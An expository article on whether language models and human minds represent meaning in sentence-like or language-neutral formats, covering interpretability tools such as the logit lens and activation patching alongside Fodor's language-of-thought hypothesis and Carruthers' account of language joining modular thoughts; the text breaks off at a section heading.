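# Whether neural networks represent meaning in a language-like or language-neutral form, and what this means for interpretability

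## What it means for a representation to be language-like or language-neutral

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between input and output, it computes with vectors, which are lists of several thousand numbers, and its design does not determine what form those vectors take. They might be structured like sentences. They might be specific to one language, most plausibly English, since many models learn mainly from English text. Or they might represent meanings in a form that French and English prompts share. Philosophers and linguists have long asked the same question about human thought. One tradition holds that people think in Mentalese, an inner symbolic language distinct from any natural language. Another holds that natural language itself joins separate kinds of thought. The question also matters in practice for language models because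 interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network is computing, often do so by turning vectors back into words.

### From prompt to prediction

A language model can be given a fill-in-the-blank prompt in French: *On offre souvent une « ___ » en cadeau, et on en trouve dans les jardins. Réponse : «* ("People often give a ___ as a gift, and one finds them in gardens. Answer:"). The right continuation is *fleur* ("flower"). This prompt adapts one from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024), a study of Meta's Llama-2 models, and the figures below are for Llama-2.

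A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 of them. Common English words tend to have their own token, while words in other languages are more often split into several. Of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried, only one had its own token. A learned table gives each token a fixed vector, with 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

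These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds something to it:

new h = old h + f(h at this position and at all earlier positions)

Here h is the vector and f is what the layer computes. One part of f, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, so *cadeau* and *jardins* can affect the computation at the end of the prompt. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start, the stream at the last position encodes little more than an opening quotation mark. By the end, it must contain the information needed to predict *fleur*. The vector at any layer and position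 is an intermediate representation, or a state for short.

To make its prediction, the model normalises the last state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, namely the dot product of the state with that token's row. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

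p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

If the model gets the French prompt right, the row for *fleur*, or for its first piece, scores highest.

### Reading and changing the states

Most interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in the space of states. On this assumption, the state at the end of the French prompt has a large component along a "flower" direction and components of various sizes along directions for French, gifts, or a noun coming next.

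Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues for the assumption in his reply to the Anthropic paper (in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). His example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines "this token is Jordan" with "the previous token was Michael" and uses the sum as a key to look up what it has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago, before it processes the words "plays the sport of". Many other names might lead to "basketball" and many later computations might need it, so representing it with one consistent direction is efficient, like a clean interface in software. Nanda allows that other arrangements are conceivable, and that a concept only one circuit uses may have no shared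 direction at all.

Three methods put features to work.

- A probe tests whether a state contains some piece of information. In its simplest form it is the dot product of the state with one direction. More often researchers train a small classifier, for instance on states from prompts about flowers and prompts about other things.
- Steering adds a chosen vector v to the state, h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding a "tree" vector in the middle of the French run might turn the answer into *arbre*.
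- Activation patching takes part of the internal state from one run and puts it into another. If a state from a prompt about trees makes the flower prompt end in *arbre*, that state carried the answer.

Patching becomes more informative when the second prompt is in English. An output of *arbre* would suggest that the transplanted state carried a concept and that other parts of the network determined the language, while *tree* would suggest that the state carried both.

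Probes show only that information is present, and a network may contain information that it never uses. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, pairs its readings with interventions. But a strong enough intervention can break the model, and the resulting change in behaviour then provides little evidence about the concept being studied.

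The method behind much of the evidence on the language of thought in models is simpler than any of these. All states have the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the model's last step early, to the state h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

logit lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), its predictions for GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. Because the stream is a sum, the same arithmetic also works on what a single layer added. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scoring one layer's contribution shows which component writes the answer, while scoring the whole stream shows where the answer becomes visible.

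Wendler and colleagues illustrate the logit lens with a prompt that asks Llama-2 to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. At the final layer, the lens ranks the correct answer, 花, first. At the layers before that, it gives the English word *flower*, even though the task involves only French and Chinese. Much of the debate is about how to interpret the appearance of this English word.

### Sentence-like and language-bound

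A 2023 news article that Wendler and colleagues quote claimed that a chatbot "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". This suggests both that the chatbot's internal states have the structure of sentences and that those sentences are in English. Either could be true without the other, but the word "language-like" tends to blur the two.

A representation is sentence-like if it consists of reusable parts whose arrangement fixes the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* counts "John ran" as a part, or constituent, of "John ran and Mary jumped", but not "ran and Mary", which has no meaning of its own. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required that someone who intends P and Q be in a state that literally contains the representation of P and the representation of Q. A network might not meet this condition,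 since a single vector could in principle stand for a whole situation without having separable parts for the things in it. Some structured representations are also unlike sentences. Maps, for example, have parts in a meaningful arrangement, but they seem to have no equivalent of "or" or "not".

A representation is language-bound if it changes when the same thought is expressed in another language, and language-neutral if it does not. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a model's internal state could be nearly the same for a French prompt and its English translation and still be somewhat closer to English words.

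Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases, here with the content "a dog bites a man":

| | Language-neutral | Language-bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence-like** | Mentalese: BITES(DOG, MAN), in symbols that belong to no natural language | An English logical form: the level of an English sentence's structure that fixes its interpretation, including who bites whom |
| **Not sentence-like** | A cloud of shared concept vectors: the directions for dog, man and biting, active together, whatever the language of the prompt | An unordered list of English words: "man", "bites", "dog" |

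Each distinction has its own test. Changing the content to "a man bites a dog" changes the representations in the top row but not those in the bottom row. Translating the prompt into French changes the right-hand column but not the left. An experiment on one distinction therefore doesn't settle the other. If French and English prompts produce the same vector, that vector could be a Mentalese sentence or an unstructured collection of concepts. If a lens prints *flower* in the middle layers, this is at most evidence for the right-hand column, not evidence that the model composes English sentences before translating them.

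Different parts of a model can fall into different cells. The first layers process input tokens and the last layers produce output tokens, so there is reason to expect both to be language-bound even if the middle layers are neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pluralism as widespread in cognitive science, where many researchers posit sentence-like representations alongside others that work more like maps or pictures.

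### The state and its readout

The table classifies states, but researchers mostly see readouts, which are the outputs that methods such as the logit lens produce for those states. A state and its readout can differ in language.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the lens can print an English word when the state favours neither language. Suppose states had only three entries: one for the concept "flower", one for language (positive for English, negative for French) and one for some other fact about the context. Let the row of W_U for *flower* be (1.0, 0.5, 0) and the row for *fleur* be (0.8, −0.6, 0). Now take the state (2, 0, 5), whose language entry is zero. The dot products are 2.0 for *flower* and 1.6 for *fleur*, so the lens prints the English word, because the English row has the larger concept entry. If the last layers then add −1 to the language entry, the scores become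 1.5 and 2.2, and the model answers in French. Normalisation would rescale both scores equally, so it wouldn't change the ranking. The largest entry in the state, the 5, has no effect on the lens's output, though later layers could still use it.

Wendler and colleagues sketch a three-dimensional picture of this sort for Llama-2. In the real model, the rows of W_U span the whole space, so no direction is strictly invisible to the lens. But the rows cover the space very unevenly, and the lens barely detects anything in the directions they cover thinly.

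The vocabulary also limits the readout. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, in another reply in Dehaene and colleagues, point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a token, while the model might have one representation for all three. The model might also have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, which no single token distinguishes. A list of words drawn from such a state would look unstructured even if the state were structured.

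Early readouts can also be unreliable, because training fits only the last state to the unembedding matrix. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) acknowledges this and limits its analysis to the last ten layers. In some models the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions at all. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this led researchers to train translators, functions that adjust a state before the unembedding step. One of these, the tuned lens, learns for each layer the adjustment that best reproduces the model's final prediction, which makes it a poor tool for the present question. On the French prompt, its target would be *fleur* at every layer, even when the state was thoroughly English, and Wendler and colleagues rejected it for this reason. The Jacobian lens, from the Anthropic paper, instead uses the average effect that a state has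 on the model's present and later output. Changing the lens can therefore change the language of the readout even when the state is the same.

### Where information comes together

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a red tulip and a question in French about the flower's colour. The model needs the photograph to identify the colour and the text to determine that the answer should be a French colour word. To produce *rouge*, it must therefore combine information from both somewhere in the network, in a form that the same computations can use. The integrating level consists of the representations in which information from different sources combines and becomes available to many processes.

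*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) mainly concerns the first half of that definition. It borrows from neuroscience the idea of a hub that integrates information from separate "spokes", such as sight and hearing, and proposes that language models learn a similar shared space for different languages and kinds of data. An example from Anthropic illustrates the second half. Once "France" is active in a certain set of a model's representations, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Butlin and his co-authors caution that many representations might be widely available, each through its own mechanism, without forming one unified stream. That would be a much looser arrangement than a single level where everything meets.

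An integrating level could fall in any cell of the table. The two traditions about human thought agree that it has sentence structure but disagree about which column it belongs in. For language models, both the row and the column are unsettled.

Researchers disagree about how closely the shared representations in multilingual models are tied to English. Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 works in concepts with a bias towards English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* also describes a shared space, which the logit lens can interpret through the model's dominant training language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations even in models trained without English or without a dominant language, which would mean that the role of English depends on the training data. It is also unclear how much of the English is in the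 hidden states themselves. Nanda suspects that English tokens may score well partly because their rows in the unembedding matrix, W_U, are longer, which would raise their rank.

Researchers disagree about whether a network's internal states record who did what to whom or only which concepts are present. How closely those states correspond to words may also change with training. Nanda raises the possibility that models which learn to reason at length in vectors, without writing out their steps, could drift away from directions that correspond to human language.

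## The view that thinking uses one format shared by speakers of all languages

If people think in Mentalese (the top-left cell of the table), a French speaker and an English speaker who both believe that a dog bit a man would have the same kind of inner sentence, which they would express in different languages. William of Ockham wrote the first systematic account of such a mental language around 1323. Jerry Fodor revived the idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975), arguing that the best psychological theories of his time already relied on it.

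### What Fodor proposed

Fodor starts with what it is to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his account as an equivalence, which in slightly simplified form is:

X believes that p if and only if X's belief box contains a representation S, and S means that p

The "belief box" is shorthand for a role, not a place in the brain. A representation is in X's belief box if X reasons from it and acts on it. Wanting and intending have their own boxes. Thinking is then a sequence in which some representations cause others.

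The representations form a language only if they are compositional, which means that their parts and how those parts are arranged determine their meaning. Most proponents, including Fodor, also hold that some of these representations contain counterparts of "and", "or", "not", "if", "some" and "all".

Fodor also claimed that thinking works by processes that respond only to the form of mental sentences. Suppose someone believes DOG BIT MAN AND MAN SHOUTED. A process that takes any sentence of the form P AND Q and writes down P will produce DOG BIT MAN. It doesn't depend on what dogs are, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Fodor thought this showed how a physical system could be rational. The same idea also explains how a rational person can hold conflicting beliefs. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent can't, although they are the same man. The philosopher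 Louise Antony uses this example in a commentary on *The best game in town* by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), a survey of the evidence for Mentalese. On Antony's account, Lois has two mental words for one person, and her reasoning depends on which word she uses.

Daniel Dennett objected that a system can act on a belief without representing it. A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", though it contained no such instruction. Fodor replied that rules can be built into a system's operations, and that a system needs to represent only what it consults as a step in its processing. Likewise, a researcher looking inside a neural network might find no state that stands for a rule, even if the network follows that rule reliably.

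Early theorists usually assumed a single language of thought. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have more recently asked how many there are, since a parrot, a one-year-old and the adult visual system might each use a different one. All people could still share the same set, whatever language they speak.

### Productivity and systematicity

People have a finite stock of concepts but seem able to think an unlimited number of thoughts. Someone who can think that a dog bit a man can also think that it bit the man's brother, or the man's brother's dentist, and so on with no obvious limit. Finitely many concepts can produce unlimited thoughts only if some rules for combining concepts can also apply to their own results. Fodor concluded that thoughts have parts, which rules of this kind combine.

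Critics respond that nobody will ever think infinitely many thoughts, so the unlimited capacity is an idealisation that needs no explanation. Defenders reply that memory and lifespan limit what people actually think (performance), but the rules set no limit on what they could think (competence). People also have new thoughts all the time, such as wondering how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations each year. This doesn't show that the capacity is unlimited, but it suggests that people recombine concepts freely, and the argument mostly depends on that.

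The argument from systematicity starts from the observation that anyone who can think that a dog bit a man can also think that a man bit a dog, and it does not rely on any claim about infinity. More generally, for any relation R, a person who can think aRb can think bRa. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same mental words in different arrangements, but would have no reason to expect it if each thought were a single unstructured symbol.

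Some philosophers, including Dennett, think this argument exaggerates how systematic thought is. The evidence also comes from introspection and from the sentences people produce and understand, so it is little evidence about creatures that don't speak. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had a version of the argument that does not rely on speech. They argued that a creature that can learn aRb can also learn bRa, which researchers can test in animals.

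Inference appears to be systematic too. Anyone who can infer P from P AND Q can make the same inference with other sentences in place of P and Q, which suggests that one operation applies in every case. Yet people often accept bad arguments because they like the conclusions, which is hard to explain if they have a reliable logical mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues respond with evidence from experiments in which participants judge only whether a conclusion is believable. People take longer to reject "Penguins fly" when it follows validly from the premises (all birds fly, and penguins are birds) than when it doesn't. They seem to register validity even when it is irrelevant to their task, and the effect persists when they have to hold something else in memory. This suggests that logical form and prior belief both influence the answer.

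All these arguments concern whether thought is language-like, not whether speakers of all languages share one format. English is also productive and systematic, so someone who thought in English sentences would show the same abilities. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, holds that natural language has a role in thought itself.

### Learning a first language

Fodor based his case for a medium of thought other than natural language on how children learn to speak. He held that they form and test hypotheses. A child learning English guesses that "cat" refers to cats and checks the guess against what adults say. To make the guess, the child needs a way to represent cats other than the English word. The same is true of a child learning Estonian. Fodor concluded that children must have a medium of thought before they have a language.

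This seems to start a regress. If learning a language requires a prior language, then learning Mentalese requires another one, and so on. Fodor's answer was that nobody learns Mentalese. He went further and argued that nobody learns any concept. Suppose a child tries to learn the concept "green or triangular" by testing the hypothesis that certain things are the ones that are green or triangular. To consider that hypothesis, the child must already be able to represent things as green or triangular, and so must already have the concept.

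By "innate", Fodor meant only "unlearned". Many readers found his conclusion absurd because it seems to imply that babies are born with a concept of carburettors, but he accepted that people acquire most concepts through experience. He denied that they do so by a rational process such as testing a hypothesis. Experience might instead cause someone to have a concept without any reasoning, much as exposure to a virus causes a cold.

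A better objection is that hypothesis testing is not the only way to learn. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build new concepts out of old ones through analogy and induction. Fodor and others replied that her account works only if children already have the concepts it is meant to explain. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that neural networks acquire concepts without testing hypotheses and that this counts as learning. If he is right, a learner does not need a prior language in which to state what a word means, and a premise of Fodor's argument is false. Children might still have such a language, but other evidence would be needed to show it.

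### Six properties to look for

Infants and animals are the obvious place to look, because they think, if they do, without a natural language. But researchers can't ask them to report their thoughts, so they need signs of Mentalese other than speech. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues propose six:

- Discrete constituents: a thinker can drop BROWN from BROWN DOG and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a brown dog, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.
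- Role–filler independence: DOG is the same symbol in BITES(DOG, MAN) and BITES(MAN, DOG), and the role of biter is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate–argument structure: applying SMOKES to JOHN yields something true or false. A picture of John can be accurate or inaccurate, but arguably not true or false.
- Logical operators: there are separate symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF, and NOT contributes the same thing whatever it negates.
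- Inferential promiscuity: representations are available for inference automatically and without the help of natural language. Someone who believes A OR B and then NOT A moves to B without deliberating.
- Abstract content: BOTTLE can stand for bottles in general, without specifying any shape or colour.

None of the six properties is strictly necessary for a language of thought, and other formats may have some of them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the properties cluster, so finding one in some part of the mind makes the others more likely there. They mostly set aside productivity and systematicity, and they allow that some languages of thought may lack these.

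### Experiments with adults

Some of their evidence for a sentence-like format comes from vision. When people follow a moving object, they seem to keep an "object file", a representation that picks out the object and stores information about it. In a typical experiment, two shapes on a screen each briefly display something, such as a letter, and then move after the displays vanish. A target then appears on one of the shapes, and people identify it faster if it matches what that same shape displayed before. The benefit persists when the first display is a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple", so the file must store something more abstract than an image. There is no such benefit when the words are only associated, like "bread" and "butter". People also sometimes misremember one object's colour as another's, as though the colour were a separate entry placed in the wrong file.

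In another commentary on the article, the philosopher Ned Block accepts much of this but thinks it concerns working memory. In his view, perception is picture-like, and memory then recodes some of its results into a more language-like form. If so, the evidence still supports a language-like format, but at a later stage of processing.

Another case concerns implicit attitudes, the quick evaluations that many psychologists attribute to simple association. Kurdi and Dunham (2021) gave participants pairs of conditional sentences about an invented character, Ibbonif. In one pair, a green circle would mean that he was trustworthy and a purple pentagon that he was malicious. Then one of the shapes appeared. Ibbonif had been paired with one good word and one bad word, so association alone should have left attitudes toward him neutral. Instead, a reaction-time test showed that attitudes followed whichever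 conditional applied. In a variant where no conclusion followed logically from the shape, the only participants whose attitudes changed were those who accepted the fallacious inference in a separate question.

This is good evidence that quick, apparently unreflective processes are sensitive to logical structure. But the participants read the conditionals as sentences and might have stored them in something close to that form, so it is not evidence that the structure is language-neutral.

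### Infants and animals

One argument for this view is that infants and some animals make logical inferences without having a natural language, so they must have logically structured representations that don't belong to any natural language. The dispute is mostly about whether infants and animals make logical inferences at all.

Much of the research tests for one inference: A or B; not A; therefore B. In a test by Josep Call (2004), an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Some animals in many species choose the other cup, and so do two-year-old children. But Mody and Carey (2016) pointed out that this choice doesn't require the concept OR. An animal might have two separate thoughts, that there may be a treat in cup A and that there may be one in cup B, and drop the first when cup A is shown to be empty.

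They therefore used two pairs of cups and hid a reward in each pair. If one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must hold a reward, while each cup in the second pair only might hold one. Two-and-a-half-year-olds failed this version, while three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeeded. In a modified version, an African grey parrot called Griffin chose the certain cup on nearly every trial and did better than the five-year-olds.

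Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of twelve-month-olds as they watched two objects, such as a snake and a ball, go behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, but the infants couldn't see which. When the snake came out from behind the screen, it followed that the ball was in the cup. Infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold something else. Before they saw what was in the cup, their pupils had widened and their eyes had moved towards the hidden object, as adults' did when making the same inference.

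Carey offers a simpler explanation in her commentary on the article. The infant keeps one memory file for the snake and one for the ball. When the snake appears, the infant matches it to its file, which leaves the ball's file for the object in the cup. This requires neither OR nor NOT, and Carey argues that it predicts the same eye movements. Irene Canudas-Grabolosa, Ana Martín-Salguero and Luca Bonatti favour a language of thought in infants and helped develop this line of research. They concede in their own commentary that it is not yet clear whether the infants represent "A or B", "maybe A, maybe B" or an unknown x.

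Carey also points to the children's ages. In the two-cup task, 15-month-olds choose the empty container half the time, even though control experiments show that they want the toy and remember it. Children succeed at 17 months, but they also understand words for "not" by 17 or 18 months. This timing is a problem for the view that the concept NOT comes before language, although it doesn't show that the word produces the concept. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suspect that younger children fail the harder tasks because their memory and impulse control are limited.

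The animal evidence is also mixed. Chimpanzees choose the certain cup only half the time in the four-cup task, like children of two and a half. Carey proposes that they imagine one possible location for the reward in the uncertain pair and treat it as equal to the certain one. That would not explain Griffin's near-perfect score, but that result comes from only one bird.

Bumblebees that had encountered objects only in darkness later recognised them by sight, which suggests that they store shape in a form not tied to touch or vision. So there is reasonable evidence for concepts without language, but much less for thoughts structured like sentences. The thoughts of infants and animals would need that structure to belong in the top-left cell rather than the one below it.

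### Do the properties point to Mentalese?

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that minds also use images, maps and perhaps formats like those of neural networks. Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery argue in their commentary that this weakens the case for Mentalese. If other formats can have the same properties, then finding those properties doesn't show which format produced them. They count four of the six properties in the research on object files, the most in any of the cases, and three in the research on implicit attitudes. They also argue that some of the properties occur together in neural networks. The outputs of BERT, an early language model from Google, show role–filler independence and predicate–argument structure.

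BERT's outputs can't settle the matter, because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the structure to be in the representation itself, not just in what the system can express. Attah and Machery also object that role–filler independence requires DOG to be the same symbol in different roles, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't explain what makes two symbols the same. This objection is harder to answer, and it raises a practical problem for anyone studying a network. The vectors for "dog" in two sentences will rarely be identical, so researchers have to decide how similar they must be to count as the same symbol.

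In their response, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) emphasise how many empirical questions remain open. That seems about right, since the evidence so far supports structured, abstract representations in several parts of the mind, but not yet a single format with all six properties.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma for neural networks

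In the 1980s, some researchers proposed neural networks as a replacement for theories on which the mind manipulates symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) replied with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. Thought involves representations, and it is a psychological law, not an accident, that thought is productive and systematic.
2. An adequate theory of the mind must explain why this law holds.
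3. Only compositional mental symbols can explain it.
4. A neural network theory either includes such symbols or does not.
5. If it does, it describes how a brain implements a symbol system and does not replace the symbolic theory.
6. If it does not, it fails to explain the law.

According to this argument, a network can be systematic, but someone could just as easily build one that represents "John loves Mary" and cannot represent "Mary loves John". Nothing about networks rules this out, so being a network can't explain why human thought is systematic. By this standard, a language model that handles both sentences because its training text contained many of each kind is systematic, but the fact that it is a network doesn't explain why.

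Some critics deny that thought is as systematic as premise 1 requires. Others reject premise 3 and look for an evolutionary explanation, since an animal that couldn't keep track of objects and their changing properties would not survive long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, accepts the conclusion and sees networks as a way to study how brains implement symbols.

The response most relevant to today's models targets step 5, including Fodor's requirement that a complex representation literally contain its parts. Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others argued that a vector can encode parts without literally containing them, for example through tensor products, as long as later computations can recover or use them. They saw this as a third option, in which representations have structure without forming a classical symbol system. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that such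 structure can't explain systematic inference in the way that literal parts can. Murat Aydede argued instead that these vectors may be another way to realise Mentalese. If he is right, the disagreement about whether a network "merely implements" symbols is partly about what to count as a symbol.

Success at language tasks does not resolve this dilemma, because the dilemma is about how a network succeeds. In a 2015 passage that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues quote, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton argued that the achievements of neural networks cast serious doubt on whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions. But only evidence about a network's internal states can show which side of the dilemma it falls on.

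### What this implies for a trained network

Fodor's hypothesis is about minds and makes no direct prediction about language models. It does suggest what to expect if a model's abilities have the same source as the one he proposed for people:

- The state for "a dog bites a man" should contain a component for the dog that recurs, in a different role, in the state for "a man bites a dog". Replacing it with a component for a cat should change who bites and nothing else.
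- If the model can infer P from P AND Q, it should do so for unfamiliar sentences as well as common ones.
- Somewhere between input and output, French and English prompts with the same meaning should produce the same structure.
- Where researchers find one of the six properties, they should be more likely to find the others.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues doubted that the vision networks of the time would do well on such tests. They cited a 2022 study in which the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon". They did not claim that networks were limited in principle, and they said they could not predict what networks would do even a year later.

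A negative result would be hard to interpret because a mind can use several formats, so sentence structure that is absent from one layer could still be present in another. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz also suggests in her commentary that two formats can behave alike once learning is over and differ only in how they develop, change and break down. If so, researchers might learn less from a finished model than from its training history.

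The hypothesis also leaves open whether a model's inner sentences, if it has any, would be language-neutral. The reasons for thinking human Mentalese is not English are that children must think before they can speak, and that infants and animals may reason without speaking. A language model has no stage before language, because it learns from text from the beginning. If it learned mainly from English, its inner sentences could be in English and still be fully productive and systematic.

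## The view that natural language joins separate kinds of thought

Peter Carruthers accepts that thoughts have parts that can recur in other thoughts, but he gives natural language a role that Fodor gave to Mentalese. In 2002, he argued that the mind contains many specialised ways of thinking and that sentences of natural language combine their results. On this view, a person can think about the shape of a room or the colour of a wall without using language, but needs a sentence to think that a toy is to the left of the blue wall.

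Carruthers claims that the sentence carries the combined thought every time someone has it. This is stronger than the claim that people need language to acquire some concepts. Few people would have the concept of an electron without being told about electrons, but they might afterwards think about electrons in some other medium. He rejects the still stronger view that all thinking takes place in language. He also presents his claim as a fact about how human minds happen to work, so other creatures might combine their thoughts differently.

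### Logical form

People need not speak these sentences, or even hear them in their heads. Carruthers identifies them with representations in logical form (LF), a level of structure that the linguist Noam Chomsky places where the language faculty meets the rest of the mind. LF fixes how to interpret a sentence. "Every student read a book" shows why the words and their order are not enough, because the sentence has two readings:

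1. For every student, there is a book that the student read, perhaps a different one each time.
   ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))
2. There is one book that every student read.
   ∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Suppose there are two students, Ana and Ben, and Ana read only *Emma* while Ben read only *Dracula*. Then the first reading is true and the second is false. If both had read *Emma*, both readings would be true.

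The readings differ in scope. In the first, "a book" falls within the scope of "every student", so the book can vary with the student. On a common analysis, the sentence has one LF for each reading:

1. [every student x] [a book y] [x read y]
2. [a book y] [every student x] [x read y]

Unlike the logical notation, an LF contains words of a particular language, grouped into phrases. It also records what each pronoun refers to but contains no sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor wrote that Mentalese has logical form too. He was referring to Mentalese counterparts of words such as "and" and "some", not to a level of any natural language.

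### From modules to inner speech

Carruthers assumes that the mind contains conceptual modules, systems that each reason about one subject, such as geometry, living things or other people's beliefs. He assumes that other mammals also have modules, and a simple system for deciding what to do. If an animal wants food and believes that going left leads to food, this system makes it go left. The system can perhaps chain such beliefs into a short plan, but it cannot merge the outputs of two modules into a new belief.

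People can evidently combine thoughts from different mental modules, so they need a medium that receives the outputs of many modules and can join them. Carruthers argues that the language faculty was already suited to this. People talk about all the subjects their modules cover, so the system that produces speech must take input from all of those modules, and grammar lets words combine regardless of their subject. He thinks visual imagery is a less likely candidate, because vision supplies the conceptual modules with input but does not receive their output.

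Suppose some keys lie in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall. The geometry module produces a thought such as KEYS IN CORNER, LONG WALL LEFT, SHORT WALL RIGHT. A module for objects and their properties produces KEYS BY BLUE WALL. The language faculty turns each thought into an LF sentence. Since English allows an adjective before "wall", the language faculty can take "blue" from the second sentence and insert it into the first, which gives "The keys are in the corner that has a long wall to its left and a short blue wall to its right." Neither module could have produced this thought. The speaker comes to have the combined thought by forming the sentence, whereas on the usual account of speech, a speaker has a thought and then finds words for it.

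The result still has to get back to the modules, none of which can use a sentence that mixes subjects. Carruthers proposes that this happens through inner speech. The speech system generates the sound of the sentence in imagination, and the comprehension system processes it much as if someone else had spoken. Comprehension produces a mental model, a roughly picture-like representation of the situation. Because modules evolved to handle perception, each can use the parts of the model that are relevant to its own subject. Their new outputs can go into another sentence, and people can direct several modules at one problem by asking themselves questions in this way. A sentence that stays in LF, without imagined sound, can also carry a thought, but that thought is unconscious.

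Inner speech seems to be common. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had people note what was in their minds each time a beeper sounded. Individuals reported inner speech on between 7 and 80 per cent of occasions, and most reported it on more than half. But his samples were small, and frequent inner speech might only express thoughts that people have already formed in another medium.

The argument also depends on conceptual modules, which many researchers doubt exist. If there are none, language has no separate outputs to join. Carruthers concedes that he cannot fully explain how the language faculty assembles a combined sentence. To put "blue" in the right place, the faculty has to determine that the short wall in one sentence is the blue wall in the other. He suggests that both sentences refer back to what the person is seeing or remembers seeing. If so, perception or memory does part of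 the joining before language does.

### Finding the right corner

The main experimental support comes from experiments on disorientation. In 1986, the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back. The box's shape alone couldn't identify the correct corner, because if that corner had a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, so did the diagonally opposite one. The rats searched both corners equally often, even though brightness and smell distinguished them. Later, toddlers of 18 to 24 months made the same mistake in a room with one blue wall, while adults went to the correct corner.

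Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tested whether adults use language to do this. The experiment used sixteen students and a white room of 1.23 by 1.92 metres, with blue cloth over one short wall. An experimenter hid a ring of keys in a corner. The student turned around at least ten times with closed eyes, then pointed to where the keys were. In the first four trials, the student also repeated a recording of newspaper articles word by word, a task called shadowing that was meant to keep the language faculty busy. Four trials without shadowing followed, and then four without the blue wall.

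Without shadowing, students used the blue wall and usually chose the correct corner. While shadowing, they behaved like Cheng's rats. They chose the two corners that fitted the room's shape as often as before, but they no longer favoured corners of the right colour.

Shadowing speech might impair students simply because it is hard, so the researchers had sixteen other students clap along to a changing rhythm instead. These students did use the wall colour, and shadowing had a significantly larger effect than clapping. In a separate test, clapping distracted students who were looking for an L among Ts at least as much as shadowing did. But only five students did each version, so the test could easily have missed a difference in difficulty. Clapping also made students worse at using the wall colour than they were with no second task, which suggests that part of the impairment has nothing to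 do with language.

Two further experiments suggest that shadowing affects how people combine the cues, not whether they notice them. In one, twelve students saw an experimenter hide a sticker behind a blue or a white wall panel. The experimenters then moved both panels out of the room, and the students reliably chose the correct colour while still shadowing. In the other, students stayed oriented but still failed to combine colour with left and right while shadowing.

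There is also evidence from children aged five to seven. Those who spontaneously used phrases containing "left" and "right" were more likely to succeed in this kind of task, while age, vocabulary and non-verbal intelligence did not predict success. Carruthers takes this as a sign that grammar matters. If language only drew attention to the wall, he argues, the use of colour words should have been the better predictor. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues allow that spatial language and spatial memory might instead both depend on something else that develops at the same age.

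### Replications, animals and toddlers

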